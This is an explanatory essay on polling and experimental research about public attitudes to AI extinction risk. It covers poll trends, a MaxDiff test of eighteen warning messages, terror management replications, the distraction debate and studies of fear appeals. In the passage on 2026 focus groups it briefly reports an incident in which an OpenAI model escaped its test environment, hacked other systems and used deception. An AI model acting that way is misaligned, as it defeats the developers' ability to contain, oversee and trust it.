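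The way a poll describes AI can change the result. In early 2023 Monmouth University found that only 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. A few months later Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48 percent. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which sounds ominous, and had given people fewer gradations of good and harm.

### What changed, and when

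Pollsters can show a trend only by repeating a question. Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives.

| Date of release | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The two-point fall between March and September is smaller than the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error, so it may be due to chance. The large change came earlier, and much of it came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell by seven points over that year while the share expecting more good fell by only four.

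Answers to other repeated questions suggest that attitudes towards AI were already worsening before September. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 percent of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points from two years earlier. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. In separate surveys with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had worsened in 2026 after improving for two years.

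Quinnipiac's results suggest that a week of frightening headlines in September did little to change how people expected AI to affect their own lives. But the question about daily life could easily miss a rise in the fear of extinction, because a person may expect AI to make daily life easier and still think it will eventually kill everyone. Quinnipiac reported no question about human survival in March, so there is no March figure to compare with September's 73 percent.

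Some fears do appear to have risen. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern in its headline, based on a poll of 18–21 September. The headline of YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports the same for Britain after the week's warnings. These findings are consistent with Quinnipiac's if the news made people think AI more dangerous to society without changing what they expected at home or at work.

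*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) goes further and concludes that belief in extinction "rose on cue" in September. Its evidence is a comparison of Politico's 63 percent with the 53 percent from Yahoo's survey, which asked a different question. Repeating Politico's question next spring would be a better test. If the figure fell sharply after the headlines died down, that would suggest the news had produced much of September's fear.

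Widespread agreement with the extinction claim predates the warnings of 2026. In YouGov's 2023 poll, which gave no time frame, 44 percent of respondents said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction.

### Saying it and acting on it

In February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of AI companies, in what one organiser called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. SmarterArticles compares this turnout with the polls and asks why people who say that AI may destroy humanity do so little about it. The march took place more than six months before Coxon resigned, so it can't show how people responded to him. People's everyday experience with AI also contrasts with their stated fears. In the Yahoo survey, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

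One possible reason is that survey respondents can call extinction likely without ever having thought about it, then forget about it. Rethink Priorities worried about collecting such pseudo-opinions, and the poll shows some sign of them. When people had to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, only 4 percent chose AI, while 42 percent chose nuclear war.

Few voters consider AI a top issue, which explains a good deal of the gap. In The Argument's poll, just 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, and about 2 percent did both. So about 7 percent of the voters who think extinction is likely put AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6 percent of voters overall. Whether voters think extinction is likely therefore does little to predict whether AI is a political priority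 for them.

Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Quinnipiac's March poll supports this, since 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs but only 30 percent of those in work were concerned about their own. If people find it hard to imagine losing their job to AI, it isn't surprising that they rarely think about AI killing everyone. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 72 percent worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects.

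SmarterArticles also notes that AI is not among the 16 national worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey. This is weak evidence that few people worry about AI, because Gallup chose the list and the survey did not measure worries left off it.

Other people may take the danger seriously but see nothing they can do. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose greatest concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up the *Terminator* films and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". If he gave up chatbots, he would lose a little convenience and the risk of extinction would barely change. Using a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that someone doesn't believe the warnings. Rutgers found that 48 percent of people who use AI every day are worried about it, roughly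 the same share as among Americans in general.

Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction within fifty years more likely were also more inclined to support a pause in AI research. This suggests that the belief has some influence on their other views, contrary to the least charitable explanation, that people hold it only in words. Both are survey answers, though, so the link doesn't prove much about behaviour.

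Low salience and helplessness probably explain more of the gap than insincerity does. The same gap exists for other dangers. Many of the 42 percent who named nuclear war presumably did nothing about it that week, and nobody concludes that they don't believe in nuclear weapons. Their inaction doesn't show whether the danger is real, but it does make the polls less useful, because an opinion that people have hardly considered is weaker evidence than one they have examined.

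### One warning, many believers

Suppose a hundred people tell you that a bridge is unsafe. If each inspected it separately, their agreement is strong evidence even if none of them is a good inspector. Even if each report is barely informative, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, a hundred independent reports multiply the odds that the bridge is unsafe by nearly 14,000. But if all hundred are relying on the same engineer's letter, their agreement is good evidence that the letter is popular and adds nothing to the engineer's opinion about the bridge.

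The public's belief about extinction is closer to the second case. Most people who read Coxon's thread couldn't check what he told them about his colleagues. When Politico asked about such warnings, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders believed them, and 26 percent thought they were marketing. Respondents were judging whether the speakers were honest, which ordinary people can do reasonably well, but an honest speaker can still be wrong about the danger. Some respondents also draw on fiction, which isn't evidence, as Theusch did when he mentioned *Terminator*.

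However, people don't simply repeat what they hear. More of them chose misuse than autonomous agents as the greater worry, which differs from the emphasis of the September warnings. In the October poll, taken after Trump had called the warnings a hoax, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. If people accept or reject a warning according to their party, their answers reflect their politics more than the facts about AI.

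First-hand experience could make the public's view more independent. People who use AI at work may notice what it can do, though this bears mainly on whether capable systems are coming. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Knowledge may lead to concern, or people who follow the subject closely may have read more of the same warnings.

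Someone who already knows what Hinton, Coxon and Amodei have said therefore learns very little about the danger from Politico's 63 percent. The same is true of the 2023 finding that most Americans thought extinction within fifty years was unlikely, since they were no better informed than the later majority. Politico's figure would be more useful to someone who had never heard the warnings, because they would learn from it that there was something to look into.

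## A test of eighteen messages about AI risk

A poll of how many people think AI might destroy humanity doesn't show whether that warning moves them more than one about their job or their children. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared such warnings directly. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans chose between 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Existential risk ranked last among the themes; the other five were children, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

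Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to make responsible AI a public priority. They and their co-authors accept that AI could cause human extinction. They looked for messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, and they argue that years of extinction warnings have failed to do this.

### The survey behind the test

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports the main results of the foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent were concerned about AI replacing human relationships, slightly more than the 57 percent concerned about mass unemployment. About two-thirds of parents would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52 percent would worry about a friendship.

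Yet when people were given a list of problems, they rated the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several things making life more pressured and less stable, and that campaigners should therefore talk about how AI affects something people already care about. This is plausible, but it also means that someone who says they are concerned about AI and jobs may be mostly concerned about jobs.

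*Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the odd result that people expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention, where experts warn that it could help someone engineer a pandemic. A reader suggested that the category covers both engineered viruses and help with the next covid, and that most people probably had the second in mind.

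Seismic also looked for the people whom a campaign could reach most easily. Respondents placed themselves between fifteen pairs of opposing statements. The analysts combined answers that tended to go together and sorted everyone into twenty groups with similar views. They then picked five groups whose members were inclined to take civic action and were either worried about AI or exposed to it at work. Members of one group, the "World Guardians", often worry about AI making decisions in war but feel their own jobs are fairly safe. The five groups are a poor guide to the public as a whole, because Seismic picked them partly for their readiness to act.

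Seismic and the Swedish organisation Futurion repeated some of the questions with 2,013 Swedes in March 2026. In Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* (2026), respondents expected AI to make almost everything worse, with healthcare among the few exceptions. Women were more pessimistic than men on nearly every issue, but the two groups shared a very gloomy view of unemployment.

### How MaxDiff works

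Each person in the October test answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents people from giving nearly everything a high score, as many do when asked for ratings.

The simplest way to score a message is to count how often people picked it as best, subtract how often they picked it as worst, and divide by how often they saw it. Suppose ten people all see the same four messages.

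| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) / 10 = +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) / 10 = +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 2 | (1 − 2) / 10 = −0.1 |
| Extinction | 1 | 6 | (1 − 6) / 10 = −0.5 |

The scores add up to zero, and they always will if people see every message equally often, because each "best" comes with a "worst". So some message must score below zero even if all ten people found all four messages alarming.

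A message's score also depends on the messages it is compared with. If the weapons message were replaced with a warning that AI will spoil crossword puzzles, and all ten people picked the new message as the worst, extinction's score would rise from −0.5 to +0.1. One person would still pick extinction as the best, and nobody would have changed their mind about it. MaxDiff ranks messages well but can't show whether any of them is persuasive.

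In the real test, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation for large differences between themes. Results for small groups of respondents are less reliable. People aged 18 to 24, for example, probably numbered little more than a hundred.

### What people chose

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so wording mattered less for them than for other themes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling.

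The mental health theme scored low almost entirely because of one message, written as a tiny story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The theme's score is the average of three messages, and the other two averaged about zero, meaning that people picked them as best and worst about equally often.

This shows how much one message can affect a theme's score when the theme has only three. Perhaps better messages about extinction would have scored higher too. Trippenbach and colleagues varied their approach, using stories, appeals to consensus and plain statements of risk, and found that the theme mattered more than the approach. But three messages are a small sample of what one could say about extinction.

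Respondents aged 65 and over reacted most strongly to the messages about children and jobs. Those aged 25 to 34 favoured the messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than other respondents did. The messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about children did especially well with women, and people without children ranked the theme second.

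Trippenbach and colleagues exaggerate when they call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" in their abstract. Their more detailed account says it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. That ranking may be partly luck, because the sample included so few people of that age, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim.

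The winning theme also may not achieve what Trippenbach and colleagues wanted. They describe the test as a measure both of which messages people find compelling and of which would make them act, but a message can be compelling without making people act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who picked the jobs message as the best every time might therefore respond by taking a course rather than signing a petition.

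### Avoiding thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and the danger has no connection with their own lives. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI.

The point about death comes from terror management theory, the idea that awareness of death causes deep anxiety, which people control by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention, but that most will then defend themselves by dismissing it.

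In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about dental pain. After a few minutes on an unrelated task, American participants read an essay criticising the United States and rate its author. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will rate the author more harshly, because they are defending their view of the world. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) summarises an influential analysis of 277 experiments, which found a moderate average effect, a correlation of 0.35.

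Several later attempts to reproduce the effect have failed. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants could not reproduce a classic result under any of the conditions tested. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more experiments, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, that did not reproduce the effect. Treger and his colleagues ran five studies and found no effect distinguishable from zero when they pooled the results.

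In one of those five studies, 47 participants wrote about the sudden end of all human life, and their later answers did not differ significantly from those of 41 people who wrote about dental pain. This is about as close as the research comes to testing a message about extinction. The result does not support the theory, though the groups were small enough to miss a moderate effect.

In *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), Chen, Benjamin and colleagues reviewed several hundred of the older experiments. They concluded that some of the effects were probably real, but most studies had too few participants and many individual results might be spurious. They advised researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18, half the earlier estimate. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is harsher about the same data, estimating that only 11 percent of such experiments, including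 unpublished ones, would give a statistically significant result, with a range of 5 to 21 percent. Chance alone would produce the low end of that range, so all the positive findings could be false.

*Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* reports the reply from the theory's defenders that one of the analyses behind these doubts may have missed a real effect because of flaws in its method. In an experiment by 22 laboratories, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, also found that writing about death brings death-related words to mind, as the theory predicts. But the effect was stronger immediately than after a delay. Many terror management researchers had expected the reverse, because they think people at first push thoughts of death out of their minds. If people don't do that, it is harder to see why they would reflexively dismiss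 a message about extinction.

The message test also gives reason to doubt that people avoid the subject of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which kill people in large numbers, came in the middle, and the AI story that Trippenbach and colleagues think engaged the public most was about a suicide. Avoidance of death is therefore the weakest of their three reasons.

### Doubling, and dangers nobody has met

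Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate the growth of anything that keeps doubling. If the length of task that AI models can do starts at one hour and keeps doubling at the pace METR reported, it will reach about 100 hours in two years. Someone who expects it to grow by one hour in each doubling period will predict fewer than eight hours.

The bias affects even highly educated people who know about it. Trippenbach and colleagues think it makes scenarios of very rapid progress feel unrealistic and so easy to dismiss. They may well be right, but large-scale job loss depends on much the same progress, and the messages about jobs ranked first. The bias could explain why people expect a catastrophe later than Coxon does, but not why they would rather hear about jobs.

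The lack of personal connection is a better explanation. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which is called the "self-reference effect". Trippenbach and colleagues extend this finding from memory to interest. Nearly everyone has had a job or been a child, but nobody has experienced being taken apart by swarms of tiny machines, one of the scenarios they mention.

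*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, looks like a counterexample because it influenced public opinion even though its viewers had never lived through such a war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. Their reply is reasonable and implies that warnings about AI could become more persuasive once something goes visibly wrong.

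### Examples that come easily to mind

For near harms, Trippenbach and colleagues again cite the self-reference effect, along with the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. Their main case is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose suicide after conversations with a chatbot was widely reported in August 2025. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. The 2023 statement on extinction and that year's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park had produced no comparable rise.

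Search figures partly reflect what the news is covering, so they are weak evidence about what people find important. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 provide a more direct test. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants used a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script cited Musk, Altman and Amodei to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

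For the second round, in August, the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Warnings that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, and people began to mention *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

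This fits the availability heuristic, but the second script also differed in other ways. For example, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some listeners less skeptical. The reaction also was not necessarily a mistake, since such an incident is some evidence that developers can lose control of an AI system. The heuristic misleads people when they treat one memorable case as typical.

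People in the first round supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That helps Trippenbach and colleagues' case, since a campaign might win support for safety rules without persuading anyone that extinction is likely.

### What last place means

A message can rank last of six and still persuade people. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52 percent of readers said that one three-minute article about superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. People are not very good at reporting how much an article has changed their minds, so experiments that compare fearful with hopeful articles are a better guide.

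The ranking is also more than a year old. It predates the Hugging Face incident and the warnings of September 2026, after which polls found high levels of stated worry about extinction. AI as a whole has become more prominent. Just over a third of people in a 15-country survey put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (Zhang and Johnson, *AI becomes a top global concern*). AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in another poll, but it had risen more than any other issue in a year (Gizmodo, *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*).

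Fear about jobs has also grown, however. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in Quinnipiac University's March poll. If all the themes became more compelling together, their ranking could be the same today. Only a repeat of the test would show whether extinction has moved up.

Its low score in 2025 is not evidence that the danger is unreal. People have no personal experience of human extinction and no past example to recall, and that would be true whether or not AI was going to kill everyone.

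The result is more of a problem for the view that people believe the extinction claim because they find it attractive. If that were generally true, messages about extinction should have done at least as well as messages about inequality, but they did worse. One could reply that a claim can be exciting to read about without being a good reason to write to Congress, and Coxon's 150 million views suggest that the extinction claim does attract attention.

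An average can also hide a small group of enthusiasts. In the ten-person example, one person picked the extinction message as the best while six picked it as the worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people already working on AI safety are unusual in being moved to act by messages about death. Their test is therefore evidence against the idea that attraction explains why 63 percent of Americans told Politico that the risk was at least moderate, but it helps very little in explaining why a few people have built their careers around that risk.

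## Two experiments with frightening news about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues' test could not show whether any of the 18 messages changed people's minds. To measure how frightening news affects readers, researchers have to show it to a randomly chosen group and compare their answers with those of people who didn't see it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news of a coming catastrophe makes people care less about the harm AI does now. Johanna Roniger, a master's student at Oxford, had earlier run a smaller experiment on whether a frightening article persuades people more than a hopeful one.

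### The distraction argument

In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature argued that extinction warnings distract from present harms. A published reply, *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Lennard (2026) restated the argument in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept six days after Coxon resigned. She argues that, whether or not the executives believe their own warnings, talk of existential risk gives them a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. She also finds the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms had been growing across party lines.

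The timing fits Amodei's explanation just as well, since he said a recent attack by AI agents had prompted him. The opposition Lennard describes also grew during three years when extinction warnings were common. It might have grown faster without them, but they didn't prevent it.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version of the argument in which extinction warnings distract people by affecting investment, public debate and legislation. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

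They find that executives do have a lot of influence over policy, but so did executives in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play down risks. AI companies also respond to present harms that threaten their brands. In February 2024, for example, Google took an image generator offline because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

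These examples show that politicians and companies have not forgotten present harms, but not that those harms got as much attention as they otherwise would have. Even the bill that Newsom vetoed took up some of the legislature's time. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so he isn't a neutral judge of the argument.

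The argument also assumes that one subject can gain attention only if another loses it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that concern about one risk can draw attention to others. They accept that there may be some trade-offs, since removing bias from AI training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument on individuals. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and ran three experiments between February and June 2024. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

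Participants then rated possible catastrophes, present harms and benefits on capability (whether AI could cause the outcome), likelihood (whether it would happen within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). The table shows how the catastrophe headlines affected these ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
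| Capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
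| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would probably look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to compensate.

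The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their average rating rose by 0.25 on a five-point scale, as it would if one reader in four moved up a point and the rest didn't change. This is a small change, but people read only five headlines.

Six of the seven results for present harms are rises, though only one of those rises is significant after the adjustment. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance. The distraction argument predicts a fall, but this one was probably due to chance, because the larger experiment in June found a slight rise. The June experiment wasn't an exact repeat, however, because all of its participants were American, whereas half of those in May were British, and each person in May rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

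The paper's title asserts that there is no distraction, which is also a stronger claim than that none was found. Based on June's figures, the true change in perceived impact was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. So if the headlines did distract people in that experiment, they did so only slightly.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents worried much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. They rated present harms as more likely and AI as more capable of causing them, as one would expect for harms that are already happening, but they rated the impact of both about the same. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the experiments, objects that people may consider a catastrophe less likely without being less concerned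 about it. The same ambiguity makes "concerned" a poor word to use in polls.

The equal impact ratings are strange, since human extinction would be a far greater loss than any number of biased decisions. The scale may explain them, because someone who has already rated mass unemployment a 9 can rate extinction no higher than 10.

The blog post then overstates the evidence in the other direction when it says that the catastrophe headlines clearly increased concern about present harms. After the adjustment, only the February result supports that claim.

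### Newsrooms, legislatures and funding

A person can start worrying about extinction without worrying less about their job. Institutions face tighter limits, because newspapers have limited front-page space, legislatures have limited sitting days and foundations have limited money. The distraction argument is therefore more plausible for institutions, but surveys of individuals can't test whether it is true of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in its review of the experiments, and cites other researchers who think that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

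The evidence on newsrooms is ambiguous. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that after ChatGPT came out, news coverage of AI focused more on risk, and journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying which ones. This would support the distraction argument if vague alarm had replaced reporting on particular harms, but newspapers may have published more about every kind of risk. A more direct test would be to count articles on a particular harm, such as biased hiring software, before and after a wave of extinction warnings.

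Some funders gave more money for work on present harms after the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. But foundations plan their grants well ahead, so the second grant may have come too early to show any effect of the warnings.

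Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, now says he was wrong about the distraction argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes remarks in which he distinguishes the opinions of individuals from the coalitions that influence policy, and he thinks distraction has happened in neither. For example, he thinks campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms both benefited from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. He changed his mind more than a year before the experiments appeared, so they were not the reason.

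All of this evidence predates the warnings of September 2026, which reached far more people. Distraction could also work in the other direction. One reader of the blog post worries that people who see a present harm as the real problem will draw money and talent away from work on preventing extinction.

### A frightening article and a hopeful one

Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

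Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised the ratings most and the hope article least. Two percent of the control group chose 7, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fear article. If the groups were of equal size, that is about 6 people compared with 27. The fear article also cut the share who chose 1 to a third of the control group's share.

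Readers found the frightening article less credible than the other articles, and Roniger's analysis suggests that this partly cancelled out the effect of the fear.

The results for policy were less favourable to the fear article. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between articles were not significant. The hope article seems to have made up for arousing less fear by being more credible and by persuading readers that regulation would work. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest among readers of the fear article.

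Roniger wrote the articles herself to keep them similar, but she used only one for each tone, so a difference in readers' responses could come from a good example or a clumsy paragraph instead of the emotion. She therefore also asked people what they had felt while reading, and those who felt more fear saw more risk. But the fear may not have caused them to see more risk, because someone who already thinks AI is dangerous is likely to find any article on the subject frightening. Roniger says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, and asks readers to treat her results with caution.

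### What health campaigns suggest

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change belief or action by arousing fear. Psychologists have studied fear appeals for decades, mostly in health campaigns. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The typical person who saw one was therefore more persuaded than about 61 percent of the people who saw a milder message or none.

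Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference in persuasiveness between very frightening and moderately frightening messages. They also found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, and no support for several predictions that terror management theory makes about messages that mention death. These findings are another reason to doubt that people reject extinction warnings to avoid thinking about dying.

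Frightening messages had a larger effect when they said that the recommended action works, as a leaflet about tetanus might say that a vaccine prevents it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons and found an average effect of 0.35 for messages with this information and 0.18 for messages without it. Assuring people that they were able to carry out the action made no clear difference.

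*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes a popular theory that predicts something like this. According to the theory, frightened people who trust a remedy try to deal with the danger, while those who see no remedy try to deal with their fear, for instance by avoiding the subject or playing it down. The figures support only part of the theory, because messages that didn't say whether the remedy works were weaker but still had some effect.

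Extinction warnings can't offer readers a way to protect themselves, as a vaccine does. A pause or a new regulator might work, but one reader's support hardly affects whether governments adopt either. The truck driver Ron Theusch meant this when he said he could do nothing to control AI. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for those about the environment and society, where one person's action also achieves little. The second figure comes from just 11 comparisons, but it is probably a better guide to AI than the overall average. It also helps explain Roniger's finding that support for regulation depended on whether people thought regulation would work.

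Some researchers think that even fear appeals about health make people defensive and succeed only in very rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles. Only one study among them measured behaviour, and it found that fear made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Fear appeals about AI may similarly change what people tell pollsters more than what they do.

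### Why tone is not evidence

Fear can get people to act on an invented danger just as well as on one that scientists have established, such as smoking. In a 1974 study included in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, Smart and Fejer gave people frightening messages about drugs. The messages about marijuana had almost no effect on people who didn't use it and a slightly negative effect on people who did. The message about a fictional drug had an effect of 1.66, more than five times the average for fear appeals. Presumably nobody knew anything about the fictional drug that they could weigh against the warning. Most people are in much the same position when they hear warnings about human extinction, whether or not the danger is real.

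Roniger randomly chose which participants read the fear article. A participant was equally likely to get it whether or not AI is going to destroy humanity, so the article's tone had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed their estimate of that risk. But the facts in the article could justify a change, for example if a participant learned from it how a criminal might use AI to start an epidemic.

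Suppose a reader puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, then reads an article whose facts should double the odds. Her estimate should rise to just under 10 percent. If she would say 15 percent after a frightening version and 7 percent after a cheerful version with the same facts, then both tones have distorted her estimate, the frightening one upward and the cheerful one downward.

Only some of Roniger's articles described efforts to reduce the risk, so her groups read slightly different facts. News of a promising safety measure is a good reason to be less worried. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore have been a sensible response to evidence, and her results can't show how large that part was.

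An estimate that rises because of tone may get closer to the truth, but only by luck.

Outside an experiment, tone sometimes carries information. If a doctor looks grave while reading a scan, the patient has reason to worry, because the doctor would probably look relaxed if the scan were clear. A frightening headline gives much less reason to worry, because an editor who wants readers may choose one whether or not the danger is real.

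## Two surveys of people before and after they heard the arguments

Roniger compared groups of readers with one another, so her results can't show how many people changed their minds. To measure that, a researcher has to ask the same person for a probability before and after an argument. Two surveys have done this with the extinction claim, one with Americans who read a short argument online and the other with an audience at Harvard that spent an hour with one of the claim's best-known advocates.

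### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote up ten arguments that AI is risky and wondered whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to convince the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes their survey of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Grace calls the survey small and scrappy and warns that it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

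Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. Each then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

Of the 500 people in the main round, 65 percent gave the same answer both times, 20 percent (roughly 100 people) raised their estimate and 15 percent (roughly 75) lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to move up or down, a gap at least this large between the two groups would occur about one time in fifteen, so this is weak evidence that the arguments persuaded people on balance.

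In an earlier round with 40 participants, by contrast, more people lowered their estimates (21) than raised them (seven), and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young now think the estimates fell because they had printed counterarguments under each argument. When they removed these, more people raised their estimates than lowered them.

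AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that humans dominate other animals because our abilities are superior, so an AI with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. It also gives the counterargument that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Someone new to the subject could easily remember that counterargument best.

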